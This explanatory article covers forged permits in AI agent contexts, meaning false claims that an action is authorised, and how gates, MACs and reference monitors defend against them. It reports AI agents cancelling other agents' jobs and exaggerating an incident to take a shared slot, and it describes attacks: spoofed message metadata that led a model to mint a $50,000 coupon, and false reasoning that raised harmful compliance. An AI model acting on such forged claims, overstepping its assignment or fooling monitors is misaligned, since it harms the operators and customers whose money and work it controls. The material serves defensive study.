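# Forged permits in the prompt: when an AI agent is told falsely that its actions are authorised

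## How an agent is told what it may do

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent combines such a model with ordinary software, called the harness, that acts on the output, so generated text can lead to an edited file, an email or a payment. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside a harness that manages instructions, tools and reusable content. Some agents also use the model's input text to determine whether somebody has allowed an action. Anyone who can add to that text can add a false permission, and the agent may act on it.

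### From a message to a tool call

The model works only from its context, the text it is given. The harness assembles this text before every output, which is called context construction. The context usually includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, documents from a search and the results of actions already taken. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by a model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines how this step affects permissions.

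*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes the system prompt, memory records and tool outputs as entering the model in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The host software can label which parts came from the operator and which from a tool, and an outsider does not control those labels. But whoever writes a tool result can include a sentence that claims authority, and the model receives that sentence as tokens like any others.

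A model requests an action by outputting a tool call, which has a fixed format that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces its next output. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that authorisation should happen at the moment of the call. For example, a credential issued at the start of a session shows that the agent may use the payment system, but not that anybody authorised a particular payment to a particular person.

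The results of an agent's actions also return to its context. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), models the agent as a feedback loop in which each observation is added to the context and shapes the next intention. A false statement that arrives early can therefore affect an action many steps later.

### One refund under two designs

In an invented example, an agent answers an online shop's customers and can issue refunds, but any refund above 200 pounds needs a manager's approval. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for 350 pounds back. The harness builds the context, the model outputs a call to look up the order, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the order record to the context. The record confirms the price and the delivery date, so the obvious next output is a refund call for 350 pounds.

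A policy engine, the component that decides whether an action is allowed, applies the 200-pound rule. If a refund is above 200 pounds, the engine checks the shop's records for a manager's approval. If it finds one, it issues a permit, which is a statement that a particular action has been evaluated and allowed. The enforcement state is the record of what the engine has checked, allowed or refused at a given moment. When the customer first writes, the 350-pound refund is an unevaluated action, meaning that no policy check has examined it. Once the engine has checked the records and found no approval, the enforcement state shows a refusal.

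In what can be called the in-prompt design, the harness writes the engine's verdict into the context. The operator instructs the model to call the refund tool only where the context shows an approval, and the payment code carries out any refund call it receives. This works adequately in ordinary cases. For example, when no manager has approved a refund, the verdict shows this, and the model tells the customer that the request is waiting for a manager.

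Now suppose the customer also writes that a manager has already reviewed and approved this refund. (The same claim could be in a delivery note that the customer filled in and the lookup brings into the context.) This is a forged permit, because it looks like a permit but the policy engine never issued it. If the model relies on it and outputs the refund call, the harness pays the refund, because no later step would reveal that the approval is missing. The problem is worse if the harness has not yet consulted the policy engine, since the forged permit is then the only statement in the context about whether the refund is allowed. The model may disregard the forged permit, but how often models do so varies with the model, the wording and the operator's instructions. Under this design, whether the harness pays out the 350 pounds depends on whether the model disregards it.

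In the gated design, the model can still believe the forged permit and make the same refund call. But every tool call must pass through a gate, which is code outside the model that can refuse the call. The gate takes the order number, the amount and the payee from the call and looks up the policy engine's own verdict on that refund. It finds no approval and blocks the payment. The model may still have told the customer that the money is on its way, in which case the shop has to write to correct the mistake.

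A gate in code is not enough by itself. If the refund tool has an argument where the model fills in whether a manager has approved, and the gate checks only that argument, the model can copy the forged claim into it and the gate will let the payment through. The approval has then travelled in-band, meaning in the same text stream as everything else the model reads, and a value the model fills in from that stream is no more trustworthy than the stream. The gate protects the money only if the approval reaches it out-of-band, by a separate path that neither the model nor anyone who supplies its text can write to.

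Several works distinguish between telling a model what it may do and enforcing it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) compares a system that dispatches every action the model emits, one that adds origin labels to the context and asks the model to refuse when the origin is untrusted, and one that places a gate on the actions. It concludes that the labels are insufficient without the gate. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* objects more generally that a prompt describes what people want from a model but cannot guarantee what the model is allowed to do. That essay is about reading sensitive documents, where the application can enforce permissions before the prompt exists by leaving out whatever the user may not see. Refunds are harder because nobody knows the exact amount and payee until the model proposes them, so the decisive check has to happen between the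 tool call and the payment.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) places the harness and the tools inside its trust boundary and the model outside it, as an "untrusted parser and planner" over text that an attacker may have written. The attacker controls content but not code, and one of the attacker's listed goals is a refund to a destination they choose. Only deterministic code can pass authority to the payment system.

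### Proof that a permit is genuine

If the gate can ask the policy engine directly, or read a database that only the engine can write to, it may need no proof attached to each permit. But permits often have to cross a network or wait in storage that other programs can alter. The engine can then attach a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) that it computes from the permit *m* and a secret key *k*. The gate holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. If someone has changed 350 to 3,500 along the way, the tags won't match, and nobody can feasibly compute a matching tag without the key. With a digital signature, the engine instead signs the permit with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This lets a component check permits without being able to sign them, which a MAC doesn't allow because the same key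 both produces and checks the tag.

Both methods fail if the signing or MAC key leaks, so that key must never appear in the context. Neither method shows whether a permit has been used before. A copy of a genuine permit has a valid tag, so it still passes the check in a replay, when it is presented again after its proper use. A valid tag also doesn't show that the engine's decision was sound.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) builds on signatures of this kind. A verifier checks a chain of signed records and, if it accepts them, creates an "execution permit". The component that carries out the action then consumes the permit. The model's explanations never count as authority. The threat model assumes that attackers cannot forge a signature while the key is safe, but can replay permits and change an action after it is authorised.

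### The reference monitor, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Security engineers argued for a gate long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances, where a malicious user with legitimate access could run his own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user or program may do. The mechanism that implements the monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to be sure that their analysis and tests of it are complete.

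Anderson used these requirements to fault GCOS III, an operating system of the day. Its memory checks lapsed while the supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, and the system with its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. The in-prompt refund design fails all three requirements. Customers can write into the text that carries the verdict, nothing forces the model to consult that verdict, and a network with billions of parameters is much further from complete analysis than GCOS III was. A gate can meet all three if it is the only route to the payment system. But as Anderson noted, the concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, so a gate that checks for a manager's approval gives little protection if a stranger can log in as the manager.

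Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the "always invoked" requirement into a general principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A permit in a prompt is such a remembered result, kept where strangers can write. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, access requires explicit permission, so a gate should refuse any action that has not been evaluated. The in-prompt design treats ordinary text as if it were what Saltzer and Schroeder called a capability, an "unforgeable ticket" whose presentation proves that the holder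 is authorised.

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its real authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let a compiler there write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information. Hardy argued that the compiler acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities separate. The code was correct when it was written, but became wrong once the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

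The refund agent is in a similar position. It holds the shop's authority to pay and takes requests from customers who have no such authority, and the shop's instructions and the customers' requests end up in one context. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection in general as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. Hardy's user only had to name a file, but the refund agent's instructions require an approval, so the customer has to supply a false one.

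### Forged permits and ordinary prompt injection

Prompt injection is the planting of text that steers a model away from what its operator or user wants, and the planted text usually gives an order. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical example, an email that tells the agent reading the mailbox to wire money to a given account. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text comes in through a document, a web page or a tool result. A forged permit is a false statement that somebody has already approved an action, and it need not contain an order. For example, a customer may openly ask for a refund, as any customer can, and only the statement that somebody has already approved it is forged.

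Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, studied a similar attack. The attacker writes a document whose text imitates labels that an application might attach, such as a statement that the source is verified or that policy permits exact quotation. Zhu classes this as a subclass of indirect prompt injection that deserves separate evaluation because the text contains no command. A filter that searches for commands would therefore miss it. The experiments measured whether models disclosed dummy credentials, so they support the distinction more firmly than any conclusion about payments.

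How a forged permit works depends on the rule it targets. "No refund above 200 pounds without approval" contains a condition, and a forged permit claims that the condition is met. A model that followed its instructions to the letter and believed the claim would pay. A flat prohibition has no such condition. *The Troy Moment* (2026) tests such a prohibition. A standing rule protects a test file, and a lower-priority message claims that the agent has permission to modify it. The paper calls this a "deception probe", as opposed to a valid authenticated grant. A model that ranks the operator's instructions above everything else can follow the rule and disregard the message. Ranking helps less with the refund, because the model must still determine whether an approval exists.

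An attacker can also combine a false claim of authorisation with an order. In Leong's example, one record in an agent's memory contains both a claim that the agent's access has been raised and an order to delete files. The claim removes the agent's reason to hesitate before following the order.

The literature has no settled name for these false claims. Leong writes of "authority spoofing". *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has a category of "approval and authority spoofing", which covers approval that the text fabricates or merely implies. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in communities of people, distinguishes "fake authorization", the claim that the owner or a policy already approved a disclosure, from "role impersonation", in which the attacker poses as the owner or a manager. This distinction is useful because a lie about who is speaking and a lie about what someone decided call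 for different checks. "Role spoofing" in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* is a lie about who is speaking, because the attacker impersonates the user, for example through a tool response.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the broader term "memory poisoning" for writing information into an agent's memory that the agent later treats as authoritative when it makes authorization decisions. In the paper's help-desk example, a log entry from an outside address contains the claim that a user named Bob is a verified administrator. The agent grants Bob administrator rights and records that it did so, and in a later session it trusts his requests more because of that record.

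Two further names describe a failure that needs no attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) uses "verification-status laundering" for cases where an ordinary summary keeps a claim of authorization but omits that nobody had verified it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examines false authority that forms in an agent's own stored notes, for example when the notes record a later restatement of a withdrawn permission as a new grant. In the refund case, a summary might shorten "the customer says a manager approved" to "a manager approved". That is also a forged permit, because the policy engine never issued it, even though nobody meant to deceive. The gate would still block the payment because the engine's records contain no approval.

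## Finding where false enforcement state can enter the context

A forged permit works only if its author can get text into the context and the harness then carries out an action because of that text. Developers can check for both conditions without knowing how often a particular model believes false claims. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every source that writes to the context.
2. Record who can alter its text.
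3. Ask whether the model could read that text as a statement that somebody has checked or allowed something.
4. Ask whether any action depends on it.

### Working through the four steps

It is safer to save the exact context that the harness sends to the model than to rely on a list drawn up from design documents, which will probably miss text that software libraries add. The saved contexts should include one from an ordinary session, one from a session resumed from a file, and one from a session long enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary.

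Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool server describes its own tools. Embrace The Red's *MCP* warns that a malicious server can take over a conversation even if the model never calls its tools, because their descriptions are already in the context. The descriptions can also contain characters that the model reads but the screen does not show, so a person who inspects them carefully may see nothing wrong.

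Developers have to record, for each field, who can alter its text. In the refund agent's order record, the price comes from the shop's database, but the customer typed the delivery note. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* applies the same rule to tools that the developer trusts. If such a tool returns text that somebody else wrote, the field containing that text does not inherit the developer's trust in the tool.

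Whether the model could read a text as authority depends partly on its wording and partly on the role the harness gives it, such as system, user or tool. Sometimes that role doesn't match the text's source. Version 1.26.0 of smolagents, a library for building agents, gives tool results the user role by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project instruction file as a user message, and the agent may be able to edit that file. When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the first agent writes the second agent's first "user" message.

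For the last step, it is quickest to start from the payment and work backwards. In the in-prompt design, the payment depends on everything the model read. In the gated design it depends only on what the gate reads, so the developer asks who can alter those inputs. For the refund agent under the in-prompt design, the inventory looks like this:

| Source | Who can alter it | What the model could read as authority | What depends on it |
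|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and templates | Developers and anyone who can edit the configuration | The refund rule, and any fixed line about checks | Every refund |
| Policy engine's verdict | The engine, and whoever maintains the code that copies the verdict into the context | The permit itself | Every refund above 200 pounds |
| Tool descriptions | Suppliers of the tools | A remark that a tool needs no approval | Which tool the model calls, and how |
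| Customer's messages | Any customer | A claim that a manager approved | The refund under discussion |
| Memory notes | The agent, and anyone whose words it writes down | A note that this customer has standing approval | Refunds in later sessions |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, plus outsiders if the search covers reviews or uploads | An apparent exception to the refund policy | The limit that the model applies |
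| Tool results | The shop's systems, plus customers for some fields | A delivery note that mentions an approval | The refund for that order |
| Other agents' reports | The other agent, and the authors of whatever it read | A statement that the refund has passed a check | Refunds that arrive through that agent |
| Saved transcripts | Any person or program that can write to the file | Earlier turns that seem to come from staff | Refunds in resumed sessions |
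| Summaries | The summarising model, and the authors of whatever it read | Claims that have lost their caveats | Every refund after compaction |

A statement of approval from any source in the table except the policy engine is at best a report that somebody needs to check, and otherwise a forgery. Customers can influence most of these sources, often through text that a model later rewrites.

### Ranking adversaries by access

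Developers can also use the inventory to list possible adversaries and rank them by how much of the context they control. Someone who writes a single retrieved document has the least control, because they write once, see no reply and cannot choose when the agent will read it. A customer can see the replies and try again. Someone who can write to a store that the harness reads back, such as a memory file or a saved session, can imitate whole turns of a conversation. An outsider may gain this access by planting an instruction that makes the agent edit the store with its own tools. The operator of a tool server or of another agent can put text into every session that uses it. The insider who configures context construction has the most control, since they decide what the model reads, in what order and under which labels.

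Knowledge of the format can make up for limited access, as a demonstration from July 2025 illustrates. *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, a second-hand write-up, attributes it to Rez Havaei, Rex Liu and Maximilian Li of General Analysis. In the scenario, a business owner had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4, to the business's text messages and its account with Stripe, a payments company. The messaging client gave the model each message's unaltered text, with labels for the date, the sender and whether the owner had written it.

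A message from the customer's side first told the model directly to create a coupon, and the model asked the owner to confirm. The attacker then sent a single message that imitated a conversation, with copies of the client's labels, in which the owner had already agreed to the coupon. The model created a $50,000 coupon without asking. The model decided from the context whether to seek confirmation, so the forged history removed that safeguard too.

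The write-up reproduces part of the client's code, which sets the genuine labels separately from the message body. If the excerpt is accurate, the harness already had a correct record that the whole message came from outside, and a gate that checked this record could have refused the coupon. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but the write-up doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. *Security Exploit Uses Claude's iMessage Integration to Generate Unlimited Stripe Coupons*, by rhavaeis, quotes the researchers' own post as saying that an attacker could call any tool "without alerting the user". The write-up is more cautious, since the call did appear on screen as a log entry. *Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons*, also by rhavaeis, linked to the post on the forum Hacker News, where one reader objected that companies like this one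 profit from the holes they publicise, and another could not find the messaging client's source code.

### An insider who changes only the menu

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies an insider who controls how the harness presents the agent's possible actions but cannot change the agent's task, rewards, scoring or permissions. The study excludes prompt injection and does not test forged permits, but it measures how far changing the way actions are presented can alter an agent's behaviour while its permissions stay the same.

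In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on a shared build system. A written record assigned one release to each agent, but the system let either agent cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi counted a crossing whenever an agent changed something that belonged to the other agent. A program identified crossings from the logs, so the count did not depend on a model's judgement.

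Kanchi varied three factors: whether the agents competed, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent as an option, and whether the prompt stated the action's consequence. Agents always had the tool for the action. Competing agents received a reward of 50 + (*S*<sub>own</sub> − *S*<sub>other</sub>)/2, where *S* is a score out of 100. An agent losing by 0 to 100 received nothing, and ruining the other release raised its reward to 50. Each cell of the table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, with a crossing.

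| Reward | Action against the other agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with consequence | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with consequence | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Under competition, stating the consequence led to a statistically significant increase in crossings for all three models. Competition without a stated consequence had a statistically significant effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller trial in a simulated queue of security incidents, with ten episodes per cell, showed a similar pattern. Kanchi writes that no model crossed in this trial when the action was not listed, but the counts include one such crossing by GLM-5, so listing the action may not always be necessary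 for a crossing.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 episodes. Their stated reasons were mostly about harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope. They might therefore be less reliable when an unauthorised action looks harmless.

Kanchi also compared two defences in a version of the incident queue where both agents could meet their deadlines. One was a reference monitor that enforced the written assignments, and the other was a smaller model that judged each call against them. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. Both defences blocked every crossing, although the monitor was guaranteed to, because it refused exactly the calls that the detector counted. Episodes in which the other agent missed its deadline fell from 15 and 14 to at most one. Neither defence stopped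 an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to take a shared slot, since this was within its assignment.

All of this happened in simulations that Kanchi built to make crossing profitable. In the build system, the agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, so the results do not show that agents gave up a workable honest route. The results are still a reason for developers to include the list of available actions in the inventory and to review changes to it as carefully as changes to permissions. The insider's advantage is that the log records the damage as the agent's own decision, which Kanchi calls "attribution laundering". The same insider could write a forged permit in the exact place and format of the policy engine's verdict, and nobody could then tell the two apart by their wording.

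### False permits with no attacker

Ordinary software can also produce a false permit by dropping the warning that a claim is unverified. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* (July 2026) measured how often this happens and how it affects decisions.

Hu wrote 40 actions that would be proper with a verified approval and risky without one. One of them was a 480-dollar refund to a customer described in a support ticket. A monitor, which is a model that approves or refuses proposed actions, judged each action under four conditions:

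- **No claim:** the monitor saw only the requested action.
- **Marker visible:** a note attributed the claim of authorisation to another agent and labelled it unverified.
- **Marker lost:** the note contained only the bare claim that the action was authorised.
- **Verified:** the note contained the same claim with the word "verified" in front.

Nine of the eleven monitors were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, ran on their providers' servers. Hu read the probability of approval from the open-weight models' output. For the hosted models, Hu used the share of approvals among five sampled answers. The table gives approval of the risky actions, in per cent, for six of the monitors.

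| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the "unverified" warning raised approval from 9% to 98% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 5% to 60% on Llama-3.1-8B. Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the warning. The others already approved most of the actions with the warning in place, so their approval had little room to rise. On Qwen2.5-3B, even a claim labelled unverified raised approval from 4% to 99%.

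On these risky actions, a bare claim worked about as well as one labelled verified. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini also approved about three-quarters of the actions when the note contained no claim. A gate built on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would have refused all of these. The warning made the monitors more cautious overall but did not help them separate good requests from bad ones. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's approval of 16 harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

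Hu then checked whether ordinary summaries and memory notes lose the warning. Two larger models labelled whether its meaning survived in 60 summaries and 250 memory notes, without being told which model had written each one. The meaning disappeared from 10 to 13% of the summaries, and most of those losses came from the smallest summariser. Memory compression, where a model shortens a note for storage, lost it in 36 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B kept the meaning in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes.

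In a full pipeline, a 1.5-billion-parameter model summarised the marked claim, a 7-billion-parameter model compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor judged the result. Across three monitors, approval of the risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. A better summariser preserved the wording of the warning in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state the authorisation first and put the warning in a separate sentence at the end.

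Hu tried several repairs within the text, with uneven results. Instructing the monitors that only verified authorisation counts removed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but made it larger on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many harmless requests whose authorisation was labelled verified. Restoring a lost warning at the end of the note cut approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but the monitors still approved between 41 and 69% of the risky actions. An explicit warning worked better than a one-word label and brought approval to zero on three monitors, although that test did not pass the warning through a summariser.

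Putting the status in a structured data field did not reliably preserve it either. After one summary by Llama-3.1-8B, the status survived in 10% of cases when it was in a field and in every case when it was in ordinary prose. With Qwen2.5-7B, it survived in about 85% of cases from a field and at most 25% from prose. Hu concludes that the system should carry the status separately from the prose, attached to the specific claim, and that the monitor should read it directly. Hu did not build such a system.

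Most of the monitors were small open-weight models, and so were the summarisers and memory compressors, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest current models. Hu also wrote the 40 actions by hand. On ATBench, an independent set of unsafe tool requests, an unsupported claim of authorisation raised average approval from 53% to 74% across nine open-weight models. That supports the general direction of Hu's results, but it measures the effect of adding a claim rather than losing a warning.

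### When a summary takes the user's place

Compaction can change who appears to have said something. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* studies tools such as Progent, which reads the user's request before any other tool runs and writes a policy listing the permitted tool calls and the limits on their arguments. Code outside the model then checks every call against that policy. Progent is therefore a gate, but it derives its rules from text and treats the latest user message as the user's own words.

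After compaction, the latest user message is often a summary that a model wrote. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses does the same.

In the paper's example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent refuses the transfer because the user only asked a question. The harness then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent uses this summary to derive a new policy, which permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

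The researchers placed the same summaries in different parts of the context to separate the effect of position from that of content. Progent wrote a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking cases when the summary was a user message, and in none of 28 when it was a tool result. Progent could avoid the problem by keeping its first policy for the whole session, but the agent then completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 when Progent derived a new policy for each request.

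The strongest summarising models in the study marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, but they rarely marked false facts. In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, stated a different account number but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). The rate was 59% when a stronger model wrote the policy, and zero when the policy was derived from the user's own words.

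The researchers prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let *g* be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and *f* the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged record. If the system sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote which part, then

*g* − *f* ≤ *D*,

where *D* is the total variation distance between the texts that result in the two cases. This distance is 0 when the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 when a test could always tell them apart. The proof rests on the fact that the system's decision is a function of the text alone, so its behaviour can differ between the two cases only as far as the texts do. A planted order looks unlike anything in a genuine record, but a false account number in an ordinary notice can look exactly like a true one. The system must then accept both equally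 often.

Deleting suspicious details from the summary is not enough either. Progent derived 410 banking policies from summaries that omitted the attacker's account, and 78 of those policies still allowed the transfer, often because they no longer specified a recipient.

### Carrying the user's own words across compaction

The paper's repair gives the agent and the policy generator different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy generator receives only what the user wrote, along with output from tools that the developer has chosen to trust. The researchers call the mechanism a gate, although it guards the text from which the policy comes, and Progent still checks the tool calls. It works in three steps:

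1. **On arrival**, the harness attaches a message authentication code to each user message and each trusted tool output. The code covers the session, a counter, the origin and the exact text: *w* = MAC(*k*<sub>1</sub>, session, counter, origin, text).
2. **At compaction**, a trusted program called the packager copies these items word for word and checks that none is missing. It computes a second code over the complete list in order: *c* = MAC(*k*<sub>2</sub>, session, compaction number, number of items, list). A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
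3. **Before the next policy**, the gate checks every item's code, the code for the list and the current number of items, and makes sure that nobody has used this list before. It then passes only these items to the policy generator. If any check fails, the policy permits no tool calls.

The codes on individual items prevent an attacker from inserting a forged user message. The code on the ordered list prevents someone from repeating or reordering genuine messages, and the count prevents them from leaving out the latest message, in which the user may have cancelled the request.

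The guarantee depends on four assumptions. First, only the software that receives messages can issue the codes, and it records each origin correctly. Second, nobody can forge a code without its key. Third, the text's bytes stay the same when the harness stores it and reads it back, and they can be decoded in only one way. Fourth, no channel that counts as authoritative carries text that the attacker can influence, and the packager and the gate work correctly, which includes keeping their counters intact. The keys and counters must therefore be out of the agent's reach, which is difficult if the agent can run code on the same machine.

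The researchers replayed 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With the summary in the user's place and no repair, 18 policies named the attacker and the agent completed 7 of the attacker's actions. With the repair, no policy named the attacker, and no attacker action succeeded while the agent read the summary. Five or six policies, depending on where the summary was placed, would still have allowed the attacker's call because the user's own request had not specified the recipient.

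The repair raised the number of user tasks the agent completed from 9 to 13 when the summary stayed in the user's place, and to 19 when the summary was also moved to a tool result. An agent that read only the user's text completed 26, close to the 27 completed without compaction. One attacker action succeeded in each of these last two runs.

In 608 further trials with eight attacks on the mechanism itself, the policy generator never received an item from the attacker or a list with a message missing. Checking each request took less than half a millisecond. The researchers have not yet built the repair into a production harness.

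A simpler fix may be enough when the harness keeps user messages where the agent cannot write. OpenAI changed Guardian, the Codex component that reviews risky calls, so that it attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When the researchers rewrote summaries in saved sessions to include a claim that the user wanted to pay the attacker, the earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 payments and the later version approved none. But the researchers' own imitation of this filter accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could write to, while the version with authentication codes rejected them.

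The refund agent needs a further change, because the paper assumes that the user is honest and the shop cannot. If a customer writes that a manager has approved the refund, the repair will carry that sentence across compaction with a valid code. The code proves only that the customer wrote it, so the approval still has to come from the policy engine's records.

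## Why a model acts on a permit nobody issued

An inventory shows where a forged permit can enter the context, but not why a model would act on it. The usual explanation has five steps, and some are much better established than others:

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| The model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens | Established, since this is how language models take in text |
| A claim of authority inside a message or document is more tokens in that sequence | Established |
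| The model cannot determine from the text alone whether anybody carried out the check that the claim describes | Established by argument |
| Models judge who is speaking partly by how a text sounds, even when its label points elsewhere | Supported by experiments on some models, with exceptions |
| Training models to be helpful makes them inclined to go ahead | Conjecture |

### What a model can learn from the text alone

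Suppose the policy engine approves a £350 refund on Monday, and the harness records the approval in a line of the context. On Tuesday the engine approves nothing, but an attacker inserts the same line in the same place. The two contexts are identical, so the distance *D* in the bound for compacted sessions is 0, and the model is equally likely to output the refund call on both days.

Most forgeries are less perfect than this. A customer's message is normally labelled with the user role, while the harness may put the engine's verdict under the system role. The forged and genuine contexts then differ, so the model could respond differently to them. The argument therefore shows that a model cannot verify a claim of approval, but not that it has to believe one. The model could also call a tool that looks up approvals in the shop's records. The tool would then do the checking, but only if the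 model calls it.

Even a correct label shows only who supplied a text, not whether the text is true. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers train models to follow the user's text as instructions and to treat tool results as information for carrying them out. An order hidden in a delivery note breaks that division, so a model that tracks the labels has grounds to ignore it. But a statement that a manager approved the refund looks like information, which is what a tool result is supposed to supply. The refund agent already relies on the same order record for the price and the delivery date. So a model could identify every source correctly and still act on a forged permit, unless it also considered that a delivery note is not evidence of a manager's approval.

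### Judging the speaker by how the text sounds

Ye and colleagues argue that models often fail at the easier task of identifying the source. They measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. To train the probes, they wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool result and the model's own reasoning. The passages were otherwise identical, so the probes could learn only how the markers change the activations. For any new token, a probe estimates how strongly the model's activations resemble those of each role.

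The researchers applied the probes to 200 real conversations on four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They took text that users had written and labelled it as tool results. The probe's score for the user role stayed between 76 and 88%, when it should have dropped to almost zero if the labels determined it. The score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. In a separate conversation about gardening, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct label, 83% with no label and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

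They then tested whether this confusion affects behaviour, using an attack that adds false reasoning written in the model's own style. Without the false reasoning, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17 to 52%. When the researchers had another model rewrite the false reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

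The quality of the argument mattered far less than its style. Absurd justifications got the models to comply in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for plausible ones. One absurd justification claimed that a drug request was permissible because of the colour of the user's shirt. This resembles a forged permit, since the false text invents a condition for permission and claims that it is met.

In another experiment, a sentence stating who was speaking had some of the effect of a real role label on the models tested. An agent had to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. The researchers wrapped this command in 212 different templates, some of which stated that the following text came from the user. These made up 24% of the templates but all of the top 5% by the probe's score for the user role. When the researchers sorted 1,000 attempts by that score, the agent uploaded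 the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

The probes also suggest a problem for genuine permits. The score for the system role fell steadily over the course of the context, and adding real system markers late in the context made no difference. If the same holds for policy verdicts, a genuine verdict that the harness inserts late in a long session may look little more official to the model than a customer's imitation.

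The probes in these experiments covered only four models, none with more than 120 billion parameters. Rewriting a text changes more than its probe score, so a strong correlation between score and success does not prove that the internal confusion causes the failure. The experiments tested commands and false reasoning, not a statement that somebody had approved a tool call, so applying the results to the refund agent is an inference.

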